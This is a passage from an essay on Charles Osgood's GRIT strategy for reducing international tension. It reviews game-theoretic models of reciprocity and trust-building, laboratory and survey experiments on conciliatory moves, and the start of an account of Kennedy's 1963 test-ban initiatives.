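If A goes back to copying B's last move after one cooperative move, the two sides take turns exploiting each other and each averages 2.5 points a round. If A cooperates a second time, even though B has just defected, both get 3 points a round from then on. This fits Osgood's complaint that the superpowers had made scattered gestures without following them up.

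A usually does not know whether B is copying A or will always defect. Suppose cooperation, once established, would last ten rounds. If B copies, A loses 1 point in the first round and gains 2 in each of the next ten, for a net gain of 19. If B always defects, A loses 1 point in each of two rounds and then stops. On average, A gains by trying if the chance that B copies is above 2 in 21, or just under 10 per cent.

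The odds look this good only because A loses so little when exploited. If A lost 20 points in each exploited round, ten rounds of cooperation would only recover the first loss, and the attempt would not be worth making. Osgood insisted on small steps, which keep the initiator's possible loss low enough that even a poor chance of success justifies the attempt.

### Errors and forgiveness

*Direct reciprocity among humans* (Rossetti and Hilbe, 2023) explains that modellers often allow for mistakes, because players sometimes defect when they meant to cooperate or misremember what the other did. In an arms race, a local commander might exceed his orders, or an analyst might mistake an exercise for preparations to attack.

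Tit-for-tat performs poorly when such errors occur. If one of two cooperating tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates in turn, and they alternate until one of them makes another mistake. That mistake is equally likely to come from the player about to defect, which restores mutual cooperation, or from the player about to cooperate, which leaves both defecting until another error starts them alternating again.

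The players therefore alternate in every second phase. In the long run they spend half their time alternating, a quarter both cooperating and a quarter both defecting. Their average payoff is ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 3 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25 a round, the same as if they had tossed coins. Without errors they would get 3. Rarer errors lengthen each phase but don't change the long-run average.

Players can avoid most of the damage from accidental defections by sometimes forgiving them. Under generous tit-for-tat, a player always answers cooperation with cooperation but lets one defection in three go unpunished. After an accidental defection, the cycle of retaliation has a one-in-three chance of ending each round, so it lasts three rounds on average. In each of those rounds, the pair earns 5 points in total instead of 6. With one mistake in every hundred moves, each player averages about 2.97 points per round.

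One in three is also the highest rate of forgiveness that doesn't reward occasional defection under these payoffs. A player who deliberately defects once gains 2 points, by getting 5 instead of 3. If the other side retaliates, the defector loses 3 points in the next round. With a two-in-three chance of retaliation, the expected loss is 2 points, which cancels the gain.

Forgiveness also gets two players out of mutual defection without any special plan. In each round there is a 5 in 9 chance that at least one of them will cooperate, so the deadlock lasts less than two rounds on average. Generous tit-for-tat is in effect a policy of occasional unilateral initiatives. The result supports Osgood's advice to continue after a setback, since the setback may have been an accident. But a rival cannot count on a generous tit-for-tat player to forgive, whereas a state following GRIT announces a schedule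 of initiatives and keeps to it.

Reciprocity doesn't have to be perfect to make cooperation the best reply. Pool and Grofman, in *Response to Partial Tit-for-Tat Strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, considered a player who copies a rival's last move with some fixed probability and otherwise does the opposite. With their payoffs, the rival did best by always cooperating if the probability was above 11/16 and by always defecting if it was below. Their German volunteers cooperated more when the computer copied them more often. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the player has to copy at least four moves in five to make constant cooperation the rival's best reply. If the player's moves had no connection with the rival's, the rival would have no reason to cooperate.

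### When a step is evidence

The other side can also learn about a government from its conciliatory steps. The political scientist Andrew Kydd built his theory of reassurance on this idea in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000). In his models, each side may be trustworthy, meaning it would rather cooperate with a cooperative rival than exploit it, or hostile, meaning it would rather exploit it. Neither side knows which the other is. A step builds trust if it is a costly signal, meaning it has drawbacks that a hostile government would be less willing to accept.

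An invented example shows how much a state can learn from a rival's conciliatory step. Suppose A thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that B is trustworthy. A trustworthy rival would take the step 90 per cent of the time, and a hostile one 30 per cent of the time. Out of 100 such rivals, 27 of the 30 trustworthy ones and 21 of the 70 hostile ones would take it. If B takes the step, the chance that it is trustworthy is therefore 27 out of 48, or 56 per cent. After a second step with the same probabilities, it rises to 79 per cent.

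Government A might estimate a 0.3 chance that its rival is friendly. Among 100 such rivals, 30 would be friendly and 70 hostile. If both kinds made a conciliatory first move 90 per cent of the time, 27 friendly rivals and 63 hostile ones would make it. The chance that a rival making the move is friendly would then be 27 out of 90, which is the same 0.3 that A started with. A conciliatory move therefore gives no information about intentions if hostile governments are as likely to make it as friendly ones.

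Doing nothing is also informative. In the original example, 3 trustworthy rivals and 49 hostile ones would not take the step, so if B does not take it, the chance that B is trustworthy drops to about 6 per cent.

The rise to 0.79 assumes that the hostile rivals that took the first step are no more likely than other hostile rivals to take the second. They may instead be patient deceivers who will take any small step while they wait for a bigger prize. In that case all 21 take the second step, along with about 24 of the 27 trustworthy rivals, and the chance that the rival is trustworthy falls slightly, to 0.54. Osgood thought that a rival would find a dozen gestures harder to dismiss than one. That is true if at least some of the remaining deceivers would refuse to make each new gesture, but a long series of equally small gestures adds little.

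### How large the first step should be

A conciliatory step damaging enough to deter a hostile government from faking good intentions usually puts a trustworthy government at risk too. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) formalizes this problem in a two-round version of Kydd's model. A trustworthy side gets 2 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for exploiting the other side, while a hostile side gets 1 for mutual cooperation and 2 for exploitation. Both types get 0 for mutual defection and lose 1 if exploited.

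In a single round, a trustworthy side should cooperate if it thinks the probability that the other side is also trustworthy is above 0.5. It would refuse at 0.3 but cooperate at 0.56, the probability after one step in the example above.

The first round has the same payoffs as the second, multiplied by a weight *w* that measures its relative stakes. Let *t* be the initial chance that the other side is trustworthy, and suppose the sides cooperate in the second round only if both cooperated in the first.

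- Cooperating in the first round costs a hostile side *w* points whatever the other does. In return it has a chance *t* of meeting a trustworthy rival that it can exploit for 2 points in the second round. It will therefore pretend to be trustworthy if *w* is less than 2*t*.
- A trustworthy side gains *w* by cooperating if the other is trustworthy and loses *w* if the other is hostile, an expected cost of *w*(1 − 2*t*). It also has a chance *t* of earning 2 points in the second round. It will therefore take the risk if *w* is no more than 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*).

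| Initial trust (*t*) | Hostile side pretends if stakes are below | Trustworthy side refuses if stakes are above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 1.50 |

When the stakes fall between the two limits, the two kinds of government always act differently. The second limit is higher than the first however low the initial trust, so a suitable first step always exists. Kydd drew a similar conclusion from his own model, in which reassurance works if trustworthy actors are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

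This answers the offensive realists, who hold that states can never be confident of each other's intentions and so must assume the worst. They argue that any step safe enough for a trustworthy state to take is also safe enough for a hostile one to fake. But the answer assumes that both kinds of government lose equally when the other side exploits them. A hostile government that had secretly kept forces in reserve would lose less. With initial trust of 0.1, once a trustworthy side stands to lose about a quarter more than a hostile one, there is no longer a step that the first would take and the second would not fake. Inspection that can find hidden reserves therefore helps to make the first step believable, as well as catching cheating.

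The table is also a problem for Osgood because he wanted the first steps to be small and safe. In this game, a step with 5 per cent of the main stakes would attract deceivers at every level of trust shown. The range of workable step sizes is narrowest where trust is lowest, which is where a government most needs GRIT, and the government has to find that range without knowing *t*. Yoder and Haynes ran the game in a laboratory and found much less cooperation than the theory predicts, especially where initial trust was low.

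### Starting small and raising the stakes

With more than two rounds, a government can start with a minor step and raise the stakes as cooperation holds, instead of relying on one well-judged move. Kydd's *Overcoming Mistrust* (2000) showed that small opening gestures can overcome mistrust even in a dilemma with many players, where one defector can spoil the result for everyone.

In two articles on "starting small", the economist Joel Watson analysed partnerships in which each partner may secretly want to betray the other and the stakes grow over time. Some betrayers act early, when they can do little damage, so a partnership that survives the early stages is more likely to be sound. If the stakes start low enough, two trustworthy partners can reach full cooperation however suspicious they were at first. The drawback is that partners who would have cooperated fully from the start must first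 spend time on small matters. *Building trust* (2021) weighs this delay against the benefits.

The speed at which the stakes rise also matters. With the hostile payoffs above, a side that exploits a cooperator now gets 2 points per unit at stake. If it cooperates now and exploits next time, it gets 1 point per unit now and 2 points per unit later, provided the other side is still cooperating. If the stakes stay level, waiting is better when the chance that the other side will still be cooperating is above one half. If the stakes double, that threshold falls to one quarter. Doubling the stakes at each step, as in the invented warhead programme in the previous section, therefore encourages a hostile rival to hide its intentions for longer.

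The biologists Gilbert Roberts and Thomas Sherratt proposed a similar strategy in 1998 to explain how unrelated animals come to help each other. Their "raise-the-stakes" player starts with a small investment and increases it whenever its partner matches or exceeds it. If the partner gives less, the player drops to the partner's level. Osgood's initiator would keep taking steps of the same size. In the warhead programme, if a rival answered two steps and then stopped, Osgood's initiator could go down to 105 warheads, while a raise-the-stakes player would stop at 165.

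All these strategies assume that each side can see what the other has done. George Downs and David Rocke dropped this assumption in *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control* (1990). In tacit bargaining, a state tries to influence a rival through what it does with its own weapons, without formal negotiation. In their models, each state may see the other's arms programme imperfectly and be unsure what the other wants.

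Imperfect observation also limits how small a step can be. If B can measure A's missile production only to within 10 per cent, it may not notice a 5 per cent cut, and A gets no credit for it. Uncertainty about what the rival wants is harder to deal with. Some rivals may prefer an arms race to mutual restraint, perhaps because they expect to win. Game theorists call this deadlock. Such a rival gains nothing from mutual cooperation, so no series of first moves will bring it about.

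### Persistence, demands and suspicion

The models give the least support to Osgood's rule that the initiator should continue for a considerable period even if the rival doesn't respond. Against a rival that always defects, the initiator loses 1 point in the prisoner's dilemma with each further step, while the rival gets 5, more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. A rival that expects the steps to continue anyway has no reason to reciprocate. Osgood's promise of larger steps provides some incentive, but with the hostile payoffs above, the steps would have to more than double before the rival preferred cooperating to taking what it already gets without reciprocating.

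A government can keep cooperating despite some defections without committing itself to do so indefinitely. Rossetti and Hilbe describe a strategy called cumulative reciprocity, in which a player counts the times it cooperated while the other defected, minus the times the reverse happened, and cooperates until the count passes a set limit. With a limit of 3, an opponent who always defects can exploit the player for only four rounds, and an isolated mistake doesn't end the player's cooperation. Osgood's minimum retaliatory force also caps the loss, but only after the initiator has given up everything above that minimum.

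How long it makes sense to persist depends on how quickly a trustworthy rival would respond. In the earlier example, where trustworthy rivals acted 90 per cent of the time, two silences in a row would bring the chance that B is trustworthy below 1 per cent, and A should stop. But suppose a trustworthy government is so frightened that it answers any given step only 20 per cent of the time, while a hostile one answers 5 per cent of the time. If the chance that B is trustworthy starts at 30 per cent, it is still about 15 per cent after five unanswered steps and 7 per cent after ten. Osgood's account of stress and habit implies that frightened governments are slow to respond. If he was right, his rule makes more sense than it first appears to. The disagreement therefore depends on how quickly frightened governments respond, which cannot be learned from the models.

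Signalling theory supports Osgood's rule against demanding a specific response, for a reason he did not give. Threats make hostile governments more likely to comply, so compliance reveals less about a government's intentions. Rewards can have the same effect. *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* presents a model in which hostile states also cooperate with a government that reliably reciprocates, so that government learns less about who is trustworthy. A government that reciprocates less gets more believable signals but gives up some cooperation in the meantime. Under GRIT, the initiator takes a larger step after each adequate response, so it gains cooperation partly by giving up information about whether the other side can be trusted.

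Osgood wanted every step to be public from the beginning, but publicity is also riskier than he allowed. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) models a trustworthy side that sends costly reassurances in private after alarming events, and a hostile side that sometimes imitates it. If there is even a small chance that these exchanges will leak, they create a public reputation that can lock the two sides into peace or conflict. Announcements help a rival understand what a step is for, which Schelling thought necessary, and they make a broken promise obvious, but they also make it harder for either side to recover from a failed exchange.

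Most of Osgood's psychology concerns how a government judges what a hostile rival would do, which the models take as given. In the belief-updating example, A knows that hostile rivals would take the step 30 per cent of the time. A government that regards its enemy as wicked and cunning might put the figure at 90 per cent, because it would expect such an enemy to try a trick. Its belief would then stay at 0.3 after any number of steps, and its reasoning would be consistent. To change its mind, the initiator would need to take steps that even a suspicious government could not imagine an aggressor taking. Osgood proposed one such step, a two-way early warning system.

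## Laboratory and survey experiments

Since the 1960s, psychologists have tried GRIT and similar strategies on several hundred volunteers. These experiments show how people respond to conciliatory steps in a laboratory, whereas game theorists have to assume how a rival will respond. More recently, political scientists have used surveys to find out how citizens judge concessions by a foreign leader or by their own.

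### Playing against a script

In the usual experiment, a volunteer plays about 30 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent who seems to be another person but is following a script. The experimenter assigns volunteers to different scripts and counts how often each group cooperates. Everyone in a group faces the same strategy, so a large difference between groups probably comes from the scripts. When two volunteers play each other, it is much harder to tell who influenced whom.

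Marc Pilisuk and Paul Skolnick published an early test of Osgood's proposal in 1968. Svenn Lindskold, a psychologist at Ohio University, later ran the longest series of tests. In his *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction* (1979), 96 volunteers, half of them women, played three blocks of ten rounds against a simulated player. In the first block the simulated player cooperated half the time, which gave the volunteers little reason to trust it. In the second block it did the same with the control group but switched to GRIT with the others, announcing a conciliatory strategy and carrying it out, with some retaliation when a volunteer exploited it. In the last block it cooperated with everyone in every round, even when exploited.

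The volunteers who had faced the GRIT strategy cooperated more than the control group in the second block, and again in the third, when both groups faced the same fully cooperative opponent. The gap in the third block must come from earlier play, which fits Osgood's view that the same act has different effects depending on how the initiator has presented it. The control group had seen an erratic player suddenly become fully cooperative without explanation. But GRIT differed from the control script in both its messages and its moves, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the announcements from that of the extra cooperation.

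Lindskold also varied whether volunteers chose before, after or at the same time as the simulated player. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier, a volunteer who chooses second and sees that the other side has cooperated can take 5 points instead of 3 without any risk. A government that closes a base while its rival watches is in much the same position as a simulated player that chooses first. In the control group, volunteers who chose second cooperated less than the rest. GRIT still raised cooperation among them. This is the most favourable result for Osgood, because this order of play most resembles a real unilateral initiative and leaves the initiator most exposed.

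A 1978 experiment was a harder test because it compared GRIT with better rivals. Thirty-two groups and 32 individuals each played against one of four opponents: GRIT, tit-for-tat, a deceptive player, or one that cooperated half the time. GRIT had an advantage for part of the game, but it had faded by the last rounds. If the experimenters divided the volunteers evenly, only eight groups and eight individuals met each opponent, so all but the largest differences would have been hard to detect. Still, the fading conflicts with Osgood's expectation that goodwill would build as the steps continued.

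The same line of research continued for another decade. In 1981 the researchers studied 48 volunteers to compare conditional and unconditional promises of cooperation, delivered in notes. In 1983 they studied 87 volunteers to compare how cooperators and competitors responded to GRIT, and in 1986 they examined which of GRIT's announcements mattered. In 1988 they followed 60 volunteers into a later bargaining task.

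In *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary*, Patchen (1987) reviewed experiments, computer simulations and studies of real states. He concluded that a policy of general reciprocity usually gains an adversary's cooperation if it also includes unilateral initiatives to break out of mutual competition. This supports only part of Osgood's proposal, because a government following Patchen's advice makes unilateral moves only when the two sides are stuck in competition and otherwise answers in kind.

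### Announcements and exploitation

A game with only two choices per round is a poor model of GRIT, since Osgood wanted the conciliatory steps to grow. Betz (1991), in *Response to Strategy and Communication in an Arms Race-Disarmament Dilemma*, gave 80 volunteers six choices per round and described the game to them as an arms race. They played against a simulated player that used either GRIT or tit-for-tat, and either communicated with them or did not.

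GRIT drew more cooperation than tit-for-tat, and GRIT with communication drew more than any other combination. The second result supports Osgood's insistence on announcements. Volunteers were also less likely to deceive a GRIT player that explained itself.

The volunteers also took advantage of GRIT more often than of tit-for-tat. Experimenters usually judge a strategy by how much cooperation it draws from the volunteer, but a government would also care about its own payoff. In an invented example, a player who cooperates in all of 100 rounds gets cooperation in 60 of them, while a tit-for-tat player gets it in 50 and both sides defect in the other 50. The generous player earns 180 points and its opponent 380, while the tit-for-tat player and its opponent earn 200 each. The generous strategy is therefore better if one counts both sides' points together, but worse if one counts only the initiator's.

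Betz suggested that GRIT might need modification to prevent exploitation. In 1995, experimenters tried adding tit-for-tat in a study of 120 volunteers, who played another six-choice game with varying levels of communication. The mixed strategy had no advantage over ordinary GRIT. This may be because GRIT already includes some retaliation, so the result does not show that retaliation is unnecessary.

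Other experiments suggest that a cooperative strategy usually needs to be conditional to work. In the 1960s, researchers studying how to induce cooperation compared two strategies. One, which they called unconditional benevolence, cooperated whatever the volunteer did, while the other rewarded cooperation and punished competition. Volunteers exploited the unconditional strategy in most of the games. The exceptions were games whose structure inclined volunteers to cooperate from the start, where unconditional cooperation rewarded and strengthened that inclination. The researchers thought the conditional strategy worked better because it gave the volunteer more information about the consequences of each choice.

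Unconditional kindness may therefore be enough in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma the rival learns from it that exploitation is safe. The laboratory versions of GRIT that did well included some retaliation, which made them somewhat tougher than the strategy Osgood described.

Another experiment tested whether a reputation for retaliation makes later conciliation more effective. Volunteers first penalised their opponent, who responded with an equal penalty, an unequal one, or none. The opponent later sent a series of honest promises to cooperate. Volunteers who had received equal retaliation cooperated more in the first block of promises, but the effect wore off. The experimenters thought this was because the opponent kept cooperating even when volunteers exploited its promises. Promises from an opponent that had never retaliated were not significantly less effective than promises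 from one that had retaliated equally.

Communication can help even when promises are not binding. In an experiment based on a formal model of an arms race, communication made players less likely to choose strategies that led to an arms race, even in a version where the only equilibrium without communication had both sides arming. Such messages seem to provide some of the understanding that Schelling thought was necessary for restraint without a treaty.

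### When both players are real

Experiments with scripted opponents cannot show how people respond to a conciliatory move from another person who is as uncertain as they are. Economists have run many repeated prisoner's dilemmas between real players, who are paid according to their results. Backhaus and Breitmoser (2022), in *Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, reanalysed 145,000 decisions from 12 of these experiments.

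The researchers found that average behaviour was remarkably stable. Players cooperated about 90 per cent of the time after both had cooperated, about 10 per cent after both had defected, and about 30 per cent after only one had cooperated, whichever player that was. The researchers divided the players into defectors, who almost always defected, and two types of cooperators, who roughly followed these percentages and differed mainly in how willing they were to cooperate in the first round.

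Tit-for-tat would always answer a unilateral initiative with cooperation, but these cooperators do so about three times in ten. As a hypothetical example of persistence, suppose A and B have both been defecting and B is a cooperator of this kind. If A keeps cooperating, B has a 0.9 chance of cooperating after a round in which it cooperated and a 0.3 chance after one in which it defected.

| Round | B's chance of cooperating if A cooperates once, then defects | B's chance of cooperating if A keeps cooperating |
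|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 36% | 36% |
| 3 | 17% | 52% |
| 4 | 13% | 61% |
| 5 | 13% | 67% |
| 10 | 13% | 74% |

A single gesture briefly raises B's cooperation but has almost no lasting effect. Persisting with gestures raises it towards a ceiling of 75 per cent. This supports Osgood's rule on persistence better than the formal models do.

A gives up more points than when the rival copied every move. With the payoffs used before, A at first falls behind a player who defected throughout and overtakes that player only in the seventh round. After 20 rounds A is about 10 points ahead if B is a cooperator and 20 points behind if B always defects. Persisting for all 20 rounds whatever happens therefore raises A's expected score only if the chance that B is a cooperator is above about two in three. A sensible initiator would watch B's response and stop early against an obvious defector.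 The experiments on unconditional benevolence also suggest that many real players would not keep to these percentages against someone who never retaliated.

Backhaus and Breitmoser also found that the proportions of the three types varied, with fewer defectors when the game was more likely to continue after each round. The cooperators' percentages hardly changed from one experiment to another and were not the best response to the payoffs. If this carries over to governments, whether a rival expects to deal with the initiator for years matters more than whether the initiator has found exactly the right size of step.

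In two simulations of business joint ventures between real players, researchers found that seeing a partner as trustworthy led to cooperation, which made the partner seem more trustworthy. Osgood expected the same cycle between states, but these participants started as partners and had no enmity to overcome.

Paid experiments have also tested the advice to start small. In 2006 the economists James Andreoni and Larry Samuelson had volunteers play a prisoner's dilemma twice with the same partner, and varied how the money was divided between the two rounds. Cooperation improved when less money was at stake in the first round than in the second. Maoliang Ye and colleagues (2020) used a group project that succeeded only if every member contributed. Groups whose required contribution rose step by step were more successful at the highest level than groups that started there or groups that began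 low and then jumped to it.

The group project was a coordination game like the stag hunt, so its result is more about the fear that others will not join in than about the temptation to exploit them. In both experiments the researchers fixed the schedule for everyone, so nobody had to take the first step alone, which is the part of GRIT that governments find most frightening. Yoder and Haynes left that choice to their players, and the results were disappointing.

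### An arms race with strikes

In the prisoner's dilemma, an initiator risks at most a payoff of 0 for a round or two, but a government worries about being attacked while it is weaker. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, built a game that includes this risk. In each of 12 rounds, two players earned between AU$1.70 and AU$3.40 from lotteries, and each could buy a "rocket" for AU$1. A player could also pay AU$1.50 to strike. If the attacker had more rockets, the victim lost all earlier lottery earnings, kept only a tenth of later ones and could not strike back. If the two had the same number, the strike ruined both. If the attacker had fewer, it ruined only itself.

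Striking earns nothing, so players who cared only about money and expected the same of each other would buy no rockets and never strike. Buying a rocket in every round would cost AU$12 out of total lottery earnings of about AU$20 to AU$41. But fear leads players to act differently. Abbink and colleagues recount that in an earlier game of this kind without rockets, up to 80 per cent of players struck although they gained nothing by it.

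To test the effect of the balance of power, they gave one player a head start of half a rocket in some games, so that the two could never be equal. Strikes became much more common. This result supports Osgood's rule that the two sides should stay roughly level where they confront each other. It also suggests that a series of cuts could be dangerous if it leaves the initiator slightly behind a frightened rival. But the danger is greater in the game, where one extra rocket lets a player strike with impunity, than it would be for a nuclear power that kept Osgood's minimum force.

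In another version, players could not see each other's stock of rockets. They struck much less often, presumably because they could not be sure of having more, but they did not buy significantly fewer rockets. The drop in strikes raises a doubt about Osgood's advice to make steps as easy to verify as possible, because openness that lets a rival confirm a cut can also show an attacker an opportunity. However, players in this game could not scrap rockets or announce a reduction, so they had no cuts to show each other.

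In the last version, the players had to bargain with each other for their earnings, and a strike ended the bargaining. Strikes became less frequent, although the arms race did not necessarily shrink. Osgood allowed economic as well as military initiatives, and this result gives some reason to think that economic initiatives could lower the risk of war before they reduced the number of weapons.

### What the games leave out

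Nearly all these experiments test only Osgood's claim about how people respond once someone else has begun GRIT. The initiator's moves are scripted, so they are not affected by fear, elections or the need to persuade an air force. The results therefore cannot show whether frightened officials would adopt such a strategy, which Horowitz doubted.

Volunteers in these experiments face an easier situation than governments do. They know the payoffs and see every move immediately. The scripted opponent always carries out its announced moves, and there are no local commanders to exceed their orders. Using a prisoner's dilemma also rules out deadlock, in which both sides would rather race than stop, so the results cannot show how often real rivals have that preference. Ten rounds against an opponent that cooperates half the time are hardly comparable to fifteen years of the Cold War.

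The stakes are also tiny. Some experimenters in the 1960s paid volunteers according to their results, but no one could lose more than a few dollars. Low stakes could distort the results in either direction. A volunteer may trust an opponent out of curiosity because a mistake loses almost nothing, or exploit one for amusement because nobody will suffer. An ordinary laboratory game also does not produce the severe stress that was central to Osgood's account of leaders.

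Most of the volunteers were students, and each usually decided alone. A government has specialists who can study a rival's behaviour for months, so it might recognise a sincere series of steps more reliably than a student. It also has departments that lose money and influence if tension falls. The 1978 experiment put half of its players in groups, which is a little closer to how governments decide, but those groups were not accountable to anyone.

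Laboratory experiments can more easily refute GRIT than confirm it. If volunteers with almost nothing to lose had ignored announced concessions, there would be little reason to expect governments to respond to them. The volunteers did respond, and in Betz's game they responded better to GRIT than to the strategy most game theorists would have recommended. These results make Osgood's psychological assumptions plausible, but they do not show that the effects are strong enough to influence a state.

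### How a public judges a rival's gesture

Survey experiments lack the repeated play of laboratory games, but their settings look more like international politics. In one experiment, volunteers played the defence minister of one of two imaginary countries, each developing weapons that made war more likely. They rated ways of influencing a country, from coercive to conciliatory, and tended to think that coercion would work better on the other country than on their own. The basic result was the same when people were simply asked to imagine themselves as citizens. This is a measurable example of one of Osgood's mirror images, and it helps explain why a policy of concessions meets resistance on both sides.

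In April and May 2021, political scientists presented 4,575 Americans with a situation much closer to a unilateral initiative. In the scenario, set in 2027, the United States and Russia were competing in the Arctic. The Russian president made a speech about finding common ground, announced that he was closing some Arctic bases, and said he would consider closing more. The researchers varied the number of bases and whether he had a reputation for favouring military or diplomatic solutions. They asked whether the American president should build more bases, keep the same number or reduce them.

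In one version, the United States was the stronger power in the Arctic, with nine bases to Russia's seven. In the other, the numbers were reversed. The table gives the share of respondents who wanted to close American bases in return.

| Russian gesture | United States stronger | United States weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Closes one base | 37% | 18% |
| Closes most bases (five of seven, or seven of nine) | 45% | 44% |

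A small step by Russia won almost as much support as a large one when Russia was the weaker side. When Russia was stronger, a small step won very little support because it would still have eight bases to America's seven, and only a closure that reversed the local balance won much. These answers suggest that the weaker side's public would be least inclined to respond to the opening Osgood recommended, a small step by the clearly stronger side. Etzioni's symbolic opening gestures would face the same problem.

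The survey may underestimate how often a real public would accept some form of reciprocation. Osgood left the rival free to choose its own response, but the respondents could reciprocate only by closing bases. Many of those who preferred to keep the existing number of bases might have supported a trade agreement or a visit. Respondents also judged a single gesture, whereas Osgood relied on a long series of them.

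The Russian leader's reputation mattered as well. After the same small gesture, respondents were 31 percentage points more likely to believe that a dove wanted peace than that a hawk did. When the United States was stronger, about 30 per cent supported closing bases in response to a hawk's small gesture, and support was 16 points higher when the gesture came from a dove. When the United States was weaker, the difference was less than 3 points and could have been due to chance. Believing that the Russian leader was sincere did little to persuade Americans to accept continued inferiority. This is an important limit on Osgood's psychology, since he expected much of GRIT's effect to come from a change in how each side saw the other.

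The researchers had expected a large concession to help a hawk overcome suspicion. Such a concession raised support for reciprocation overall, as signalling theory predicts, but it did not significantly narrow the gap between hawks and doves. Osgood's observation that people suspect a trick when an enemy behaves well seems to apply especially to a leader known for threats. A government that wants to start GRIT after years of belligerence may therefore have to make more than a few large concessions before its rival's public believes it.

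None of the respondents made policy, so to estimate how officials might react, the researchers looked separately at people who resembled political elites in age, sex, education, income and interest in politics. They found much the same pattern. This evidence is indirect, because an official with access to intelligence might rely less on a leader's reputation or might already hold a firmer opinion of the leader.

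### Hawks and doves at home

The saying "only Nixon could go to China" means that a hardliner can make peace with an enemy with less political damage. *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks 2019) tested this idea in a series of survey experiments and found that hawks are better placed at home to begin a reconciliation. Voters had more confidence in the policy when a hawk pursued it, and they were more likely to see a conciliatory leader as a moderate if that leader was a hawk. Hawks kept their advantage whether the attempt succeeded or failed.

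Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, explains the usual reasoning that voters, who know less about foreign affairs than leaders do, have to judge whether a concession is wise partly by who proposes it. A dove might make a concession in any circumstances, but a hawk would presumably do so only if the circumstances called for it. A hawk's concession may also attract voters in the centre, whereas a dove has an incentive to act tough to avoid being accused of weakness.

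This is a serious difficulty for GRIT, because the leaders most likely to adopt Osgood's strategy are doves, who would find it hardest to defend at home. The reaction to *The Liberal Papers* in 1962 suggests what they could expect. A hawk could defend the strategy more easily but would have more trouble convincing the rival. Osgood's rules help a little with both problems, since a published schedule lets a dove show voters the policy's limits and commits a hawk to more than one gesture.

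Goldfien argues that the hawk's advantage depends on elections. Where voters cannot remove a leader, credibility with the public matters less, and a dove is free to act on a sincere wish to cooperate. Members of a ruling elite may be able to remove a dictator, but they usually know enough about foreign affairs not to need a hawk's reassurance. He therefore expects hawks to achieve reconciliation more reliably in democracies and doves in autocracies. He tested the theory on Reagan with Gorbachev and Begin with Sadat. Both pairs combined an elected hawk with an unelected dove and ended in reconciliation, so they show how this combination can work but not how often others fail.

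Earlier research that Goldfien reviews also suggests that dovish leaders may wait to pursue diplomacy until they are comfortably ahead in the polls. If they also wait until they expect a favourable answer from abroad, their successes will look more impressive in the historical record than they should, because the rivals who reciprocated may already have been willing to respond.

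## Kennedy's initiatives of 1963 and Etzioni's account of them

The best-known attempt at something like GRIT between real governments is the American–Soviet thaw of 1963. It began with President Kennedy's speech of 10 June, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and had slowed by the time he was assassinated on 22 November.

### The speech and the pledge

In a speech at a graduation ceremony in Washington, published as *American University Commencement* (1963), Kennedy mostly asked Americans to re-examine their attitudes to peace, the Soviet Union and the Cold War. He described the superpowers as caught in a "vicious and dangerous cycle" of mutual distrust and competing weapons, a description that matches the spiral model. He quoted a Soviet military textbook that accused the United States of preparing a preventive war, called the charge baseless, and recalled the proverb that the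 wicked flee when no man pursues. Dean Acheson had used much the same proverb in 1949 to dismiss foreign fears of NATO. But Kennedy also took the textbook as a warning to Americans not to form an equally distorted picture of the Soviets.

Kennedy still called the communist drive to impose a system on other countries the primary cause of world tension. He said the US commitment to West Berlin was undiminished and ruled out any deal with the Soviet Union at the expense of other nations.

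Near the end of the speech, Kennedy announced two decisions. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had agreed to hold high-level talks in Moscow on a treaty banning all nuclear tests. To show good faith, the United States would also refrain from testing in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so". He added, "We will not be the first to resume."

The pledge was narrower than later summaries suggest. It covered only the atmosphere, so American underground tests could continue. It had no end date and required no inspection, though each superpower could usually detect the other's atmospheric tests from a distance. It held only as long as "other states" did not test in the atmosphere, so, read literally, a French or Chinese test would have released the United States as much as a Soviet one. Neither superpower had tested in the atmosphere since the end of 1962, so Kennedy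 was giving up only the option to resume. He said the declaration was no substitute for a binding treaty.

The word "resume" referred to the collapse of an earlier moratorium. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) recounts that in March 1958 the Soviet Union said it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. All three stopped seven months later, after many hurried tests. The moratorium lasted nearly three years, despite doubts about verification and pressure at home to resume, until Moscow began testing again in September 1961. With this wording, Kennedy placed the blame for any second collapse on whoever tested first.

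By the logic of costly signals, the pledge was weak evidence of American intentions, because a hostile government that had just finished a series of tests could have made the same promise and given up almost nothing. Any effect it had must have come mostly from the speech around it, which gave the Soviets a context for interpreting the promise.

### Who moved first

The table follows the main steps from June to October, including two proposals that led nowhere.

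| Date in 1963 | Step | Who moved first | The other side's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June | Pledge not to resume atmospheric tests | United States | In kind: the Soviet Union also held off |
| 11 June | End of Soviet objections to UN observers in Yemen | Soviet Union | In a related field: the United States stopped opposing the credentials of Hungary's UN delegation |
| 12 June | Publication of Kennedy's speech in *Izvestia* | Soviet Union, in answer to the speech | None needed |
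| 15 June | Halt to Soviet production of strategic bombers | Soviet Union, in answer to the speech | No American halt of the same kind |
| 20 June | Hot line between Washington and Moscow | United States, before the speech | Joint agreement |
| 5 August | Treaty banning tests except underground | Soviet Union, years earlier | Joint agreement |
| 20 September | Proposal for a joint expedition to the moon | United States | No acceptance |
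| Summer and autumn | Proposal for a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact | Soviet Union | No agreement |
| 9 October | Permission for a wheat sale | Soviet Union, as buyer | Different in kind: the United States allowed the trade |
| 17 October | UN resolution against nuclear weapons in orbit | United States in 1962, then the Soviet Union | In kind |

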